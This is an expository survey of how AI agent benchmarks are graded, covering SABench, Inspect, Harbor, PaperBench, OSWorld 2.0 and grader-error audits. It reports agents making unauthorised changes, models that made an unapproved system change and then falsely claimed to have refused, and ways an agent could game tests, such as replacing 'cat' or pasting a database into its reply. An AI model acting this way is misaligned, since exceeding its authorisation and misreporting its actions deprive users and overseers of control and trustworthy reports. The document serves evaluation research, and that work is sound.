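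*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents that achieve a goal also exceed their instructions. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and each task specifies which changes the user has authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage also comments on a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included at least one unauthorised change.

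About three quarters of those runs came from ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change it makes counts as unauthorised. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. On the remaining tasks, the share was 4.1%, which better estimates how often an agent does what the user asked but also makes unauthorised changes.

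Checking only whether an agent met the goal also hides differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

Many of these changes would still be visible at the end. A comment stays in the ticket system, and a forwarded email normally stays in the sent folder. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to check only a few selected conditions. A rule against any other changes would catch much of the damage, but it would miss changes the agent reversed and actions the database doesn't record.

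A log of the agent's actions can fill part of that gap. SABench's grader extracts every successful change from the log, along with the tool used, the object and fields affected, and whether anyone outside the organisation could see the result. It repeats the changes in order on a copy of the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal, and compares each one with the set of authorised changes. This catches an unauthorised change even if the agent later undoes it.

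The method requires someone to decide what a request authorises, and reasonable people may disagree about whether moving a meeting includes notifying the guests. The grader also treats trivial and disastrous extra changes alike. It ignores failed calls, so an agent that tries to delete a table but lacks permission receives no penalty. The database-damage study counts such attempts separately. Its researchers also planned to measure whether agents copied protected rows into their output, but the scoring program did not include that check. Comparing the database before and after would not have revealed such a leak.

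The agent's own statements are a poor substitute for either kind of evidence. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents a task involving a system change that needed a review board's approval, so the correct behaviour was to stop and wait. Models from one family made the change but said they had refused, so a grader that relied on the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Comparing the database before and after the run revealed the change.

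Khurdi also found that a clean result from one run is weak evidence of safety. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no model caused damage in every run of a task. Evaluators therefore need to check for damage over repeated runs, just as they do to estimate pass^k.

A third approach checks particular actions as well as the state of the environment. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark of 416 desktop tasks, some of which require the agent to hand control to a person, for example to log in. Li and colleagues also check the agent's final message in 30 of their tasks, such as whether it protects confidential information and agrees with what the agent did. An attempt passes only if it meets every condition.

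An action check that requires a particular sequence of calls fails an agent that finds another valid route, a fault it shares with the early benchmarks that compared agents with human demonstrations. Forbidding specific actions, or requiring one event before another, is safer because it leaves other routes open. In Mei Davis's case, a program could require a message from the customer between the agent's offer and the return of the bottle. This check would catch an agent that never waited for a reply, but someone would still have to read the message to know whether the customer had agreed.

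## How evaluation software came to score a running environment

A grader needs the shop's database to check Mei Davis's return and the conversation to check that she agreed to it. Early evaluation harnesses gave graders only the model's answer, which was enough for the benchmarks of the time.

### Three grader interfaces

Suppose an agent has to add up the invoices in a folder and save the total, 1250, in `/app/total.txt`. The three graders below are simplified, but each uses the evidence its harness provides.

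EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is one of the programs that produced conflicting MMLU scores in 2023. For a multiple-choice question, its graders receive the log-probability of each option and check whether the right one scores highest. For a written answer, they receive text. A filter extracts the answer from that text, and a metric compares it with the stored answer.

```
def grade(reply, stored_answer):
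    found = re.search(r"The total is (\d+)", reply)    # filter
    answer = found.group(1) if found else ""
    return 1 if answer == stored_answer else 0         # metric
```

A scorer that checks only the agent's reply passes an agent that writes "The total is 1250" without saving the file, and fails one that saves the file but replies "Done".

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the harness's developers concentrated on such restricted answers because the best tools for recognising when two differently worded answers mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice and string matching avoid this problem, but they give a grader only the answer to examine.

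The UK AI Security Institute, UK AISI for short, released a harness called Inspect in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* describes a grader as a function of two inputs, the target and the task state, which includes the messages and the model's output. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* adds that the function can also open the agent's sandbox:

```
async def score(state, target):
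    try:
        saved = await sandbox().read_file("/app/total.txt")
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return Score(value=INCORRECT)
    correct = saved.strip() == target.text
    return Score(value=CORRECT if correct else INCORRECT)
```

This grader scores both agents correctly. It could also run a command in the sandbox to confirm that the invoices hadn't changed, or search the messages to see what total the agent reported.

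Terminal-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of command-line tasks such as building the Linux kernel, runs tests inside the agent's container. In its original format, a parser in the benchmark's own code turned the test output into a pass or a fail. The same team later built Harbor, a more general harness. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* calls the old arrangement awkward because each task depended on code kept elsewhere. A Harbor task has its own test script, which writes the score to a file:

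```
#!/bin/bash
if [ "$(cat /app/total.txt)" = "1250" ]; then
  echo 1 > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
else
  echo 0 > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
fi
```

Since the script needs only a container and a place to write a number, other software can run the same task. For example, Meridian Labs' package *Inspect Harbor* runs Harbor tasks in Inspect.

### Grading before the environment disappears

Inspect deletes an attempt's containers after the task, so a grader that reads files has to run before then. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes an option to keep the containers so that a developer can look inside one when a verdict seems wrong.

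Harbor keeps the tests out of the container image and copies them in at grading time, because an agent that could read the script above would find the answer in it. Under Terminal-Bench's format, some task writers had accidentally copied their tests into the image.

Copying the tests in late doesn't protect them from what the agent left behind. An agent could replace `cat`, the program that prints the file, with one that always prints 1250. Harbor (2026) introduced an option to run the tests in a second, clean sandbox, which receives only the files that the task's writer listed. The tests then can't check anything else, such as whether a web server is still running.

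Changes an agent leaves in its environment can cause a false pass even when the agent isn't cheating. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce the results of research papers. The code may work only because the agent installed a package by hand. UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* therefore reruns the code in a fresh sandbox before a model grades the results.

The grader's file permissions matter too. Suppose the container holds an answer file that only the administrator account can read, and the agent turns `total.txt` into a link to that file. A grader that reads as administrator follows the link and finds the right answer. Inspect lets the grader read with the agent's permissions instead, so that it can't open the answer file.

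Inspect gives each attempt its own sandbox. By default, it also rejects configurations that let a Docker container write to files on the host machine, because an agent with that access could rewrite the configuration and give later attempts more privileges.

Both the agent and the tests need time limits, since either can hang. The sample configuration in Harbor's *Task Structure* allows each two minutes. A clock-time limit can fail an agent just because the model's provider was busy, so UK AISI also offers a limit on working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a connection or retrying failed requests.

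Limits on output can cause a state check to give a wrong result without warning. When a command in Inspect's built-in sandboxes prints more than 10 MB, the harness keeps only the end of the output and still reports success. A check that printed a large database could miss the first rows. UK AISI advises writing the output to a file and reading that, because an oversized file causes an error.

Using several graders changes the error rates. Anthropic gives the example of a security fix scored by five graders: tests for empty and missing passwords, a rubric for code quality, automatic code analysis, a check that the security log recorded a blocked login, and a list of required tool calls. If an attempt had to pass all five, and each independently failed 3% of good attempts, 14% of good attempts would fail. Anthropic says that unit tests and a rubric are usually enough for coding tasks.

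Inspect's "cascade" has the opposite effect. It runs graders in order and stops at the first pass, so an exact match can pass the easy cases before an expensive model grades the rest. Because any grader in the chain can pass an attempt, false fails become less common, but false passes accumulate. UK AISI therefore warns against putting a lenient grader early in the chain.

### Failed or never graded

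A grader can also produce no verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates this case from a fail according to whose output was faulty. If the model under test ignores the required answer format, the attempt fails. If a model grader replies without a readable grade, the attempt is unscored and doesn't affect the average. A crash during grading, such as from a container failure, is logged as an error.

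UK AISI gives an example with four attempts: one right, one wrong, one grading error and one unreadable grade. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. A harness that recorded them as failures would report 1/4, but if both were successes, the true figure would be 3/4. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the graded attempts, but in Zhu's test the unreadable replies came from only a few questions. Reports should therefore give the number of ungraded attempts next to the score.

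Even a carefully designed harness can lose this distinction. If one of two attempts at a task is correct and the other is unscored, Inspect averages them to 1.0 and counts the task as fully scored. If a grader returns "pass" instead of one of Inspect's own labels, Inspect scores every success as 0 unless the developer supplies a conversion.

Harbor's sample test script has a similar weakness. It downloads and runs a testing program, then writes 1 if the command succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. A failed download therefore gets the same score as a wrong solution. With a separate grading sandbox, task writers can install the program in advance.

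### What can be graded again

Graders often have mistakes, and correcting one takes little work if the evidence it grades still exists. The command in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* applies a new grader to a saved log without rerunning the model, and by default keeps the old scores beside the new ones. This works for any grader that needs only the answer or the transcript. It doesn't work for the invoice grader, which needs the sandbox's files, because the log doesn't contain them and Inspect has deleted the sandbox.

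In some environments, a small saved result is enough to rebuild what a grader needs. For SWE-bench, a saved patch and the original repository are enough to run new tests. In other cases, someone has to decide in advance what to save. Harbor, for example, can run a command that copies a database into a file before the containers shut down. If the copying fails, Harbor records this in a list of collected files but doesn't fail the attempt, so a grader that doesn't check the list could take the missing file as a sign that the agent didn't do the work.

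Harbor's *Regrade* describes running new tests on these saved files without changing the agent's work. It requires a single-step attempt, a separate sandbox for the new tests, and that every file they need still exists. If an evaluator saved only `total.txt`, a new grader could accept "1,250" as well as "1250", but it could not check whether the agent had deleted an invoice. Saving the whole disk would help, though in September 2026 Harbor still listed better snapshots as future work.

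Another way to recover a lost state is to repeat the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. Liu did this for τ-bench's airline tasks. Among attempts that already had a grade, the replay got the same grade 97% of the time for the scaffold written for the benchmark and 84% for the general-purpose one. Replay is harder on the live web, where the same click may lead to a different page a month later.

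It also requires the original software. Developers usually refer to a container image by a tag, such as `python:3.12-bookworm`, and the publisher can attach that tag to a newer image at any time. A digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, always identifies the same image.

### Silent errors on two leaderboards

Liu's November 2026 audit examined only the published files of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the τ²-bench leaderboard. None of the errors it found stopped the evaluation software or produced an implausible number.

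One of them caused the 13-point gap between two scaffolds on the airline tasks, where the harness stored ungraded attempts as failures. The general-purpose scaffold often sent one closing message and exited, which didn't trigger the grader. Regrading recovered 23 passes on tasks that required a database change, and the agent had made the change in all 23. Across 27 runs of the two scaffolds, grading every attempt reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs. Liu proposes printing the share of attempts that were graded with each score. A line such as "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have alerted readers that many attempts were ungraded.

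A second error affected the saved records. τ-bench's grader calculates the goal database by performing the correct actions in the same environment object that the agent used, and the harness saved those actions as the agent's own. The grader's actions appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence. Anyone who regraded or studied these records would credit agents with the grader's work. Liu recommends labelling every action with its source.

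The leaderboard also overstated the cost of many runs, because the logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the call inside it, and the harness added both. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so cost comparisons between runs were wrong. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Counting only the outer calls, and publishing the ratio between that total and the reported one, would reveal the double counting.

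τ²-bench's developers corrected the grader for its banking tasks, announced the change and published scores from before and after. The correction reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Scores from the old and new graders therefore don't belong in the same ranking.

Other changes to τ²-bench came with less warning. An update revised the success criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking. On telecom tasks, the regrading command failed to recognise the name of one type of agent and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. It warned about each failed call but still produced scores, and the scores for four sets of results fell by 59 to 82 points.

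To check for these cases, Liu proposes publishing the version of the grader and task data with every score, and listing the verdicts that a regrade changes. The command should also stop when too many replayed calls return a different result from the original.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers confirmed its three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website, but the archived numbers stayed the same. Liu therefore also suggests putting a list of known errors inside the archive, so that people who download the archive will find the list. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. The first error can occur in any benchmark that waits for a formal ending before it grades, whereas a question-answering benchmark normally compares each answer with its reference straight away.

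### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can't allow for a change of grader if they don't know which version produced a score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports in which the same model's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and the version label of the official one had since moved. After reading for an afternoon, the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

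They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks of questions or short programs. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it and its code repository disclosed five things: the exact benchmark and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, lowered the agent papers' average. Their scores don't support this, since the average without that category is 0.36. Cost made the largest difference, because none of the agent papers reported it.

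None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by a digest, and seven received half marks for identifying the benchmark and grader. The SWE-bench paper, for example, which scored 0.20 overall, gives the location of the tasks but not the version of the tasks or the grader used for its results.

The audit is a pilot. One person scored each paper once, and had to rely on the abstract and the repository for two of the agent benchmarks. Some marks were debatable. For example, the SWE-bench paper received 0 for its harness, although the category arguably didn't apply because the paper tested models without an agent scaffold. Later reports that use these benchmarks may disclose more than the original papers did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend that harnesses save these details automatically with every run.

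## Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that worked correctly for hours and missed the last step. This loses little information on a two-minute task, but more as tasks get longer. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason in *OSWorld 2.0* for abandoning the pass-or-fail scoring they associate with the first OSWorld. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, and gives the example of a support agent that identifies a customer's problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to issue the refund. That agent is better than one that fails immediately, but a developer who sees only zeros can't tell them apart. Since the customer gets no refund from either agent, a partial-credit score can't replace a measure of whether the task was finished.

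### What earns the credit

Evaluators often divide a task into checkpoints, which are conditions that each earn part of the credit. They test most checkpoints with code. A weighted rubric similarly gives each criterion a share of the credit, but a model or a person usually marks the criteria.

When the result is a number, the grader can measure how far the agent moved from the starting value towards a target:

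credit = (start − result)/(start − target)

Suppose a program takes 10 seconds and the target is 2 seconds. An agent that cuts the time to 4 seconds earns (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every halving of the time as equal progress, the same result earns log(10/4)/log(10/2) = 0.57. The evaluator's choice of scale affects how much a small final improvement is worth. This method also needs a number that captures the whole task. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) argue that no such number could cover the replication of a research paper.

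An evaluator can also use guided subtasks, a series of questions that lead to the solution, such as which file contains a fault and then which line causes it. If the evaluator supplies the answer to each question before asking the next, an agent that fails an early question can still earn credit for later ones. But the questions also divide the problem for the agent, so the score doesn't measure how far it would have got without this help.

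### From checkpoints to a score

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks. Agents use its internal websites and exchange messages with colleagues played by a language model. Each checkpoint has a number of points that reflects its importance, and the score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned/total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

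An agent with three of four points scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.375. Earning the fourth point completes the task and raises the score to 1, an increase of 0.625, which is five times as much as each of the first three points adds.

Other benchmarks combine checkpoints differently. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a rubric item can have prerequisites, and it fails if any of them fails. The partial score is the share of items that pass, and a task counts as a success only if every item passes. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 10 and counts a score of 6 or higher as a pass.

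The table applies these rules to a refund task with four equal checkpoints: identify the problem, verify the customer, issue the refund and send a confirmation. In the column with prerequisites, the refund depends on the verification and the confirmation depends on the refund.

| What the agent does | Share of checkpoints | Half for points, half for finishing | Share with prerequisites | Pass at 60% |
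|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Identifies the problem and verifies the customer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Everything except the verification | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Everything except the confirmation | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |

Refunding a stranger is worse than forgetting a confirmation message, but only the rule with prerequisites scores the two mistakes differently. Under that rule, though, a single false fail on an early item also removes the credit for everything that depends on it. The 60% threshold counts some partly finished tasks as passes, so a reader who sees only the pass rate may assume that the agent finished them.

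The best agent that Xu and colleagues report, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Solving the formula for points earned gives an average of 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% per task, and about 26% on the tasks the agent didn't finish. The published score of 39.3% is therefore the midpoint between the share of tasks finished and the average share of points earned.

### A tree of requirements

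PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. Its rubrics contain 8,316 requirements that a grader marks individually. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They kept dividing requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes.

Each rubric is a tree. The root represents replicating the whole paper, the branches represent its contributions, and the leaves are single requirements that pass or fail. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the root is scored the same way.

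Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 3 and 1. The first has three leaves: the code exists (weight 1), the experiment runs (weight 1) and the results match the paper (weight 2). The agent passes the first two, so this contribution scores 2/4 = 0.5. The second contribution has two leaves, and the agent passes both, so it scores 1. The root then scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625. The agent passed four of the five leaves, or 80%, but its score is lower because the leaf it failed carries the most weight.

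The fresh rerun described in the previous section also excludes results the agent typed in by hand. The rubric still gives credit for code that looks correct but has produced no results, because matching a published result is hard and Starace and colleagues wanted scores to improve gradually. This credit can be large. In a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4%, while the same agent scored 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so writing plausible code was a weak guide to replicating a paper.

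Partial scores also allowed researchers to compare people and agents over time. On a small set of papers, o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people with doctoral training in machine learning overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the best human attempts at three papers averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. With pass-or-fail scoring, both would probably have scored zero the whole time.

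A language model marks the leaves, because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission. To test this grader, Starace and colleagues marked partial replications of five papers by hand. With o3-mini as the model, the grader's accuracy and F1 were both 0.83, compared with an F1 of 0.49 for random guessing. Grading cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830.

About one verdict in six was therefore wrong. Independent errors would largely cancel across a rubric with hundreds of leaves, but errors in the same direction would not. If the grader passed 17% of unmet requirements, an agent that did nothing useful would score about 17%. Agents based on o3-mini averaged 2.6%, so the grader must have passed a far smaller share of unmet requirements in weak submissions. The harness also gives zero for every execution and result requirement if a submission lacks the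 script that runs it. The grader's accuracy was measured on the five test replications and doesn't show how far off any particular agent's score is.

### Long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, published in June 2026, has 108 tasks on a desktop computer with 31 purpose-built websites, including email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. Some tasks change while the agent works, for example when a manager sends a new budget limit. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

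Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The grader tests all of them against the final state, so an agent can do the work in any order. Most checks read files and application data, like the getters in the first OSWorld. Model graders contribute 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score for any task. They answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement.

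The chosen grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with people on 98.5% of these checkpoints in a test covering 20 tasks. If that rate holds elsewhere, its errors could change the overall score by only about 0.2 points. This grader did much better than PaperBench's, but it also had narrower questions to answer.

One task asks the agent to claim expenses for a conference and a talk. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy, find receipts in the email inbox, check the charges against a bank account, and recover an employee number from an old claim. In one run of 493 steps, an agent submitted a claim with five expense lines and three supporting documents. It scored 0.76 because it entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The agent did much of the work correctly, but a finance department might still send the claim back.

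Yuan and colleagues count a task as complete only if its score is exactly 1. The table gives this full-completion rate and the mean score for several agents. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the mean score on the tasks each agent did not complete. "Batched" means the agent could take several actions at each step.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Mean score | Mean score on unfinished tasks |
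|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher mean score than Opus 4.7, but its completion rate is five points lower. With only 108 tasks, chance could explain either difference. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its mean score was only 11% higher in relative terms, but it completed 58% more tasks.

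### Why so few tasks are complete

Part of the gap between mean score and completion rate is arithmetic. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.95, its mean score would be 95%, but it would complete only 0.95^27 ≈ 25% of the tasks. Real failures are not independent. Opus 4.8 had a mean score of 54.8%, and an agent that passed each checkpoint independently with that probability would almost never complete a task of this kind. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of them, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

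The gap also depends on the kind of work. On 43 tasks that require tracking many items, such as the rows of a purchase order, Opus 4.7 without batching earned 52.5% of the credit but completed only 11.6% of the tasks. On six tasks with a constantly changing screen, it earned 36.1% and completed 33.3%. An agent can get most rows of a table right and still fail the task because one is wrong, whereas an agent that can't close a moving pop-up may get no further.

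GPT-5.5 also did worse on longer tasks, completing 24% of those that take people less than 45 minutes and none of the 17 that take more than 163 minutes. Yuan and colleagues read the records of the attempts and found that agents dropped stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted without checking. Each of the five models they analysed spent less than 7% of its activity detecting and repairing its own errors.

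Some of the gap may come from the grader, because a single false fail stops an attempt from counting as complete. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a perfect agent, its mean score would fall by only 1%, but its full-completion rate would fall by 24%. Yuan and colleagues describe a false fail in a visa application task. Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate was $6,000 short, asked for a new one and submitted the form. Its remaining loss of credit came from a fault in how the evaluator compared values.

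### Credit without progress

A mean score has the opposite weakness. An agent can earn credit without advancing the task, because some checkpoints are already met before it starts. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted checkpoints, and six require new work while four require existing records to stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing scores 0.4. The same flaw helped the empty agent pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a pass-or-fail benchmark.

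Evaluators can find this problem by running the grader on the untouched environment before any agent acts. If the untouched environment scores s₀ and an attempt scores s, the share of the available improvement is:

adjusted score = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)

An agent that completes three of the six new conditions and damages nothing has a raw score of 0.7 and an adjusted score of (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5. An agent that does no useful work and damages two records has a raw score of 0.2 and an adjusted score of −0.33, so the harm shows up as a negative score.

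Another solution is to keep such conditions out of the progress score. OSWorld 2.0 separately reports side effects such as damaged documents and leaked passwords. One agent uploaded a code repository as instructed but left a secret key in it, a mistake that might not affect the progress score. MiniMax M3 scored zero on 49 of the 108 tasks, so those tasks probably give no credit for what was already true at the start, unless the model damaged it.

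Easy steps can also inflate a score. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of agents that learn from recordings of people, reproduces a four-item rubric from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal computer tasks. The task is to drag one card on a project board from "Todo" to "In Progress". One item requires the agent to open the right board, and another requires it to locate a card before moving it. An agent that did both and then stopped could pass half the items without changing the board.

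The same rubric also scores the agent's method, because a third item requires it to drag with the left mouse button. An agent that moved the card to the correct column through a menu would lose that credit. The requirement is defensible here because the instruction says "drag", but the user probably cares only where the card ends up. Some of TheAgentCompany's checkpoints also inspect the agent's browsing history or sequence of actions. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took. An exception is a step that matters in itself, such as verifying a customer before a refund.

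Weighting steps by value reduces the credit for easy ones. In the refund task, an evaluator could give the refund 70% of the credit and each of the other steps 10%. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer would then score 0.2 instead of 0.5. PaperBench similarly weights each requirement by its importance, not its difficulty. But importance is a judgement, and another evaluator might choose different weights. Xu and colleagues had someone other than the task's writer check every allocation of points for consistency. Evaluators could also recalculate the scores with equal weights to see whether the ranking of agents changes.

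### The mean and the full-completion rate

Even with good weights, an average score can hide how rarely an agent finishes a task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for WeaveBench, a set of 114 long computer tasks. Qwen3.5-397B had a mean score of 0.318 but passed only one task (0.9%). GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had a mean of 0.065 and passed none.

The two measures can also rank agents differently. On WeaveBench, with Opus 4.7 as the model, the scaffold OpenClaw passed more tasks than the scaffold Hermes Agent (35.1% against 28.1%) but had a lower mean score (0.482 against 0.516). Someone who needs finished work would prefer OpenClaw, while someone who plans to complete the work by hand might prefer Hermes Agent.

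Labels can conceal which measure a reader is seeing. *Work2Skill* points out that OSWorld's official reporting script calls the mean score a "success rate", although some of its graders return partial scores. For normalised task scores g₁ to g_N, each between 0 and 1, the two quantities are:

mean score = (100/N) × Σ gᵢ

full-completion rate = (100/N) × (number of tasks with gᵢ = 1)

On 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the first OSWorld, GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 74.5% and received full credit on 71.0% of the tasks, so calling the mean a "success rate" makes little difference. On 64 tasks from MyPCBench, its mean was almost the same, 74.7%, but it received full credit on only 23.4%. Calling both means "success rates" would hide the fact that the agent finished about three times as large a share of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified as on MyPCBench.

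A mean score can also hide an improvement. When GPT-5.5 received written tutorials made from human demonstrations, its mean score on MyPCBench rose by only half a point, to 75.3%, but it earned full credit on 24 tasks, up from 15.

Evaluators should publish both the mean partial-credit score and the share of tasks completed, and preferably the share that earned no credit. On OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 had a mean score of 22.3%. It completed 5 tasks, partly completed 54 and scored zero on 49.

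## Audits of tests and state checks

The mean score and the full-completion rate can be only as accurate as the checks used to compute them. To measure how often checks are wrong, researchers re-examine recorded attempts or give the grader work whose quality they already know. Most of the errors they find affect agents that were honestly trying to do the task.

### Recorded failures that were not failures

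In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The attempts came from OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images), WorkArena (office tasks in the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions that require searching the live web).

The researchers sorted the attempts into genuine failures, checker errors, broken tasks and unclear cases. A checker error is a false fail. A broken task is one that no agent could have completed, for example because a website was down.

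Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 attempts, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 attempts on which the models had disagreed, about either the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. The researchers used the human labels for these 104 attempts and the models' shared labels for the other 46.

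| Benchmark | Fails examined | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Checker errors accounted for 10.7 percentage points and broken tasks for 4.7. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the answer matching marked it as a fail. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, from another. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery percentage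 of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WorkArena had no wrong fails out of 24, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and WebArena had 5 out of 23, which is compatible with a true rate of 10% to 42%. The types of error are more informative. WebArena's errors came from answer matching, most of OSWorld's from state checks that didn't allow for a valid alternative solution, and all of AssistantBench's from tasks that could no longer be completed on the live web.

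The result also depends on who judges and whether they see screenshots. On the 104 attempts that all four annotators labelled, which included the hardest cases, Claude marked 7.7% of the checker's fail verdicts as wrong, while one group of people marked 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 checker errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

### Why a share of fails is not an error rate

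The 10.7% is a share of the fails, not the false-fail rate b. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 1,000 attempts and all the passes are correct. If 10.7% of the 700 fails are grader errors, the grader failed 75 of 375 good attempts, so b is 20%. If the agent instead passes 700 attempts, the same share means the grader failed 32 of 732 good attempts, so b is 4%.

In the notation of the opening section, the relation is:

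share of fails that are false = pb/(pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If a grader fails 5% of correct solutions and passes no incorrect ones, false fails make up 1% of all fails when an agent solves 20% of tasks and 31% when it solves 90%. As agents improve, grading errors therefore account for a growing share of their recorded failures, even if the grader doesn't change.

Dong and colleagues sampled only work that the five benchmarks had marked as failing, so their audit can't estimate how often the benchmarks passed incorrect work. For the same reason, correcting the errors they found could only raise scores.

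### False passes and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in both directions. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers how a benchmark sets up its tasks, grades them and reports results. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten.

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader only checks the agent's reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by pasting in the whole database.

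WebArena had similar faults. Its substring rule was too lenient, as described earlier, and its model grader accepted an empty reply when the stored answer was "N/A". These faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena's matching also rejected good answers, so the benchmark was too strict with some agents.

KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors. It compares each program's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The tests varied the values in the input arrays but never the arrays' size or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

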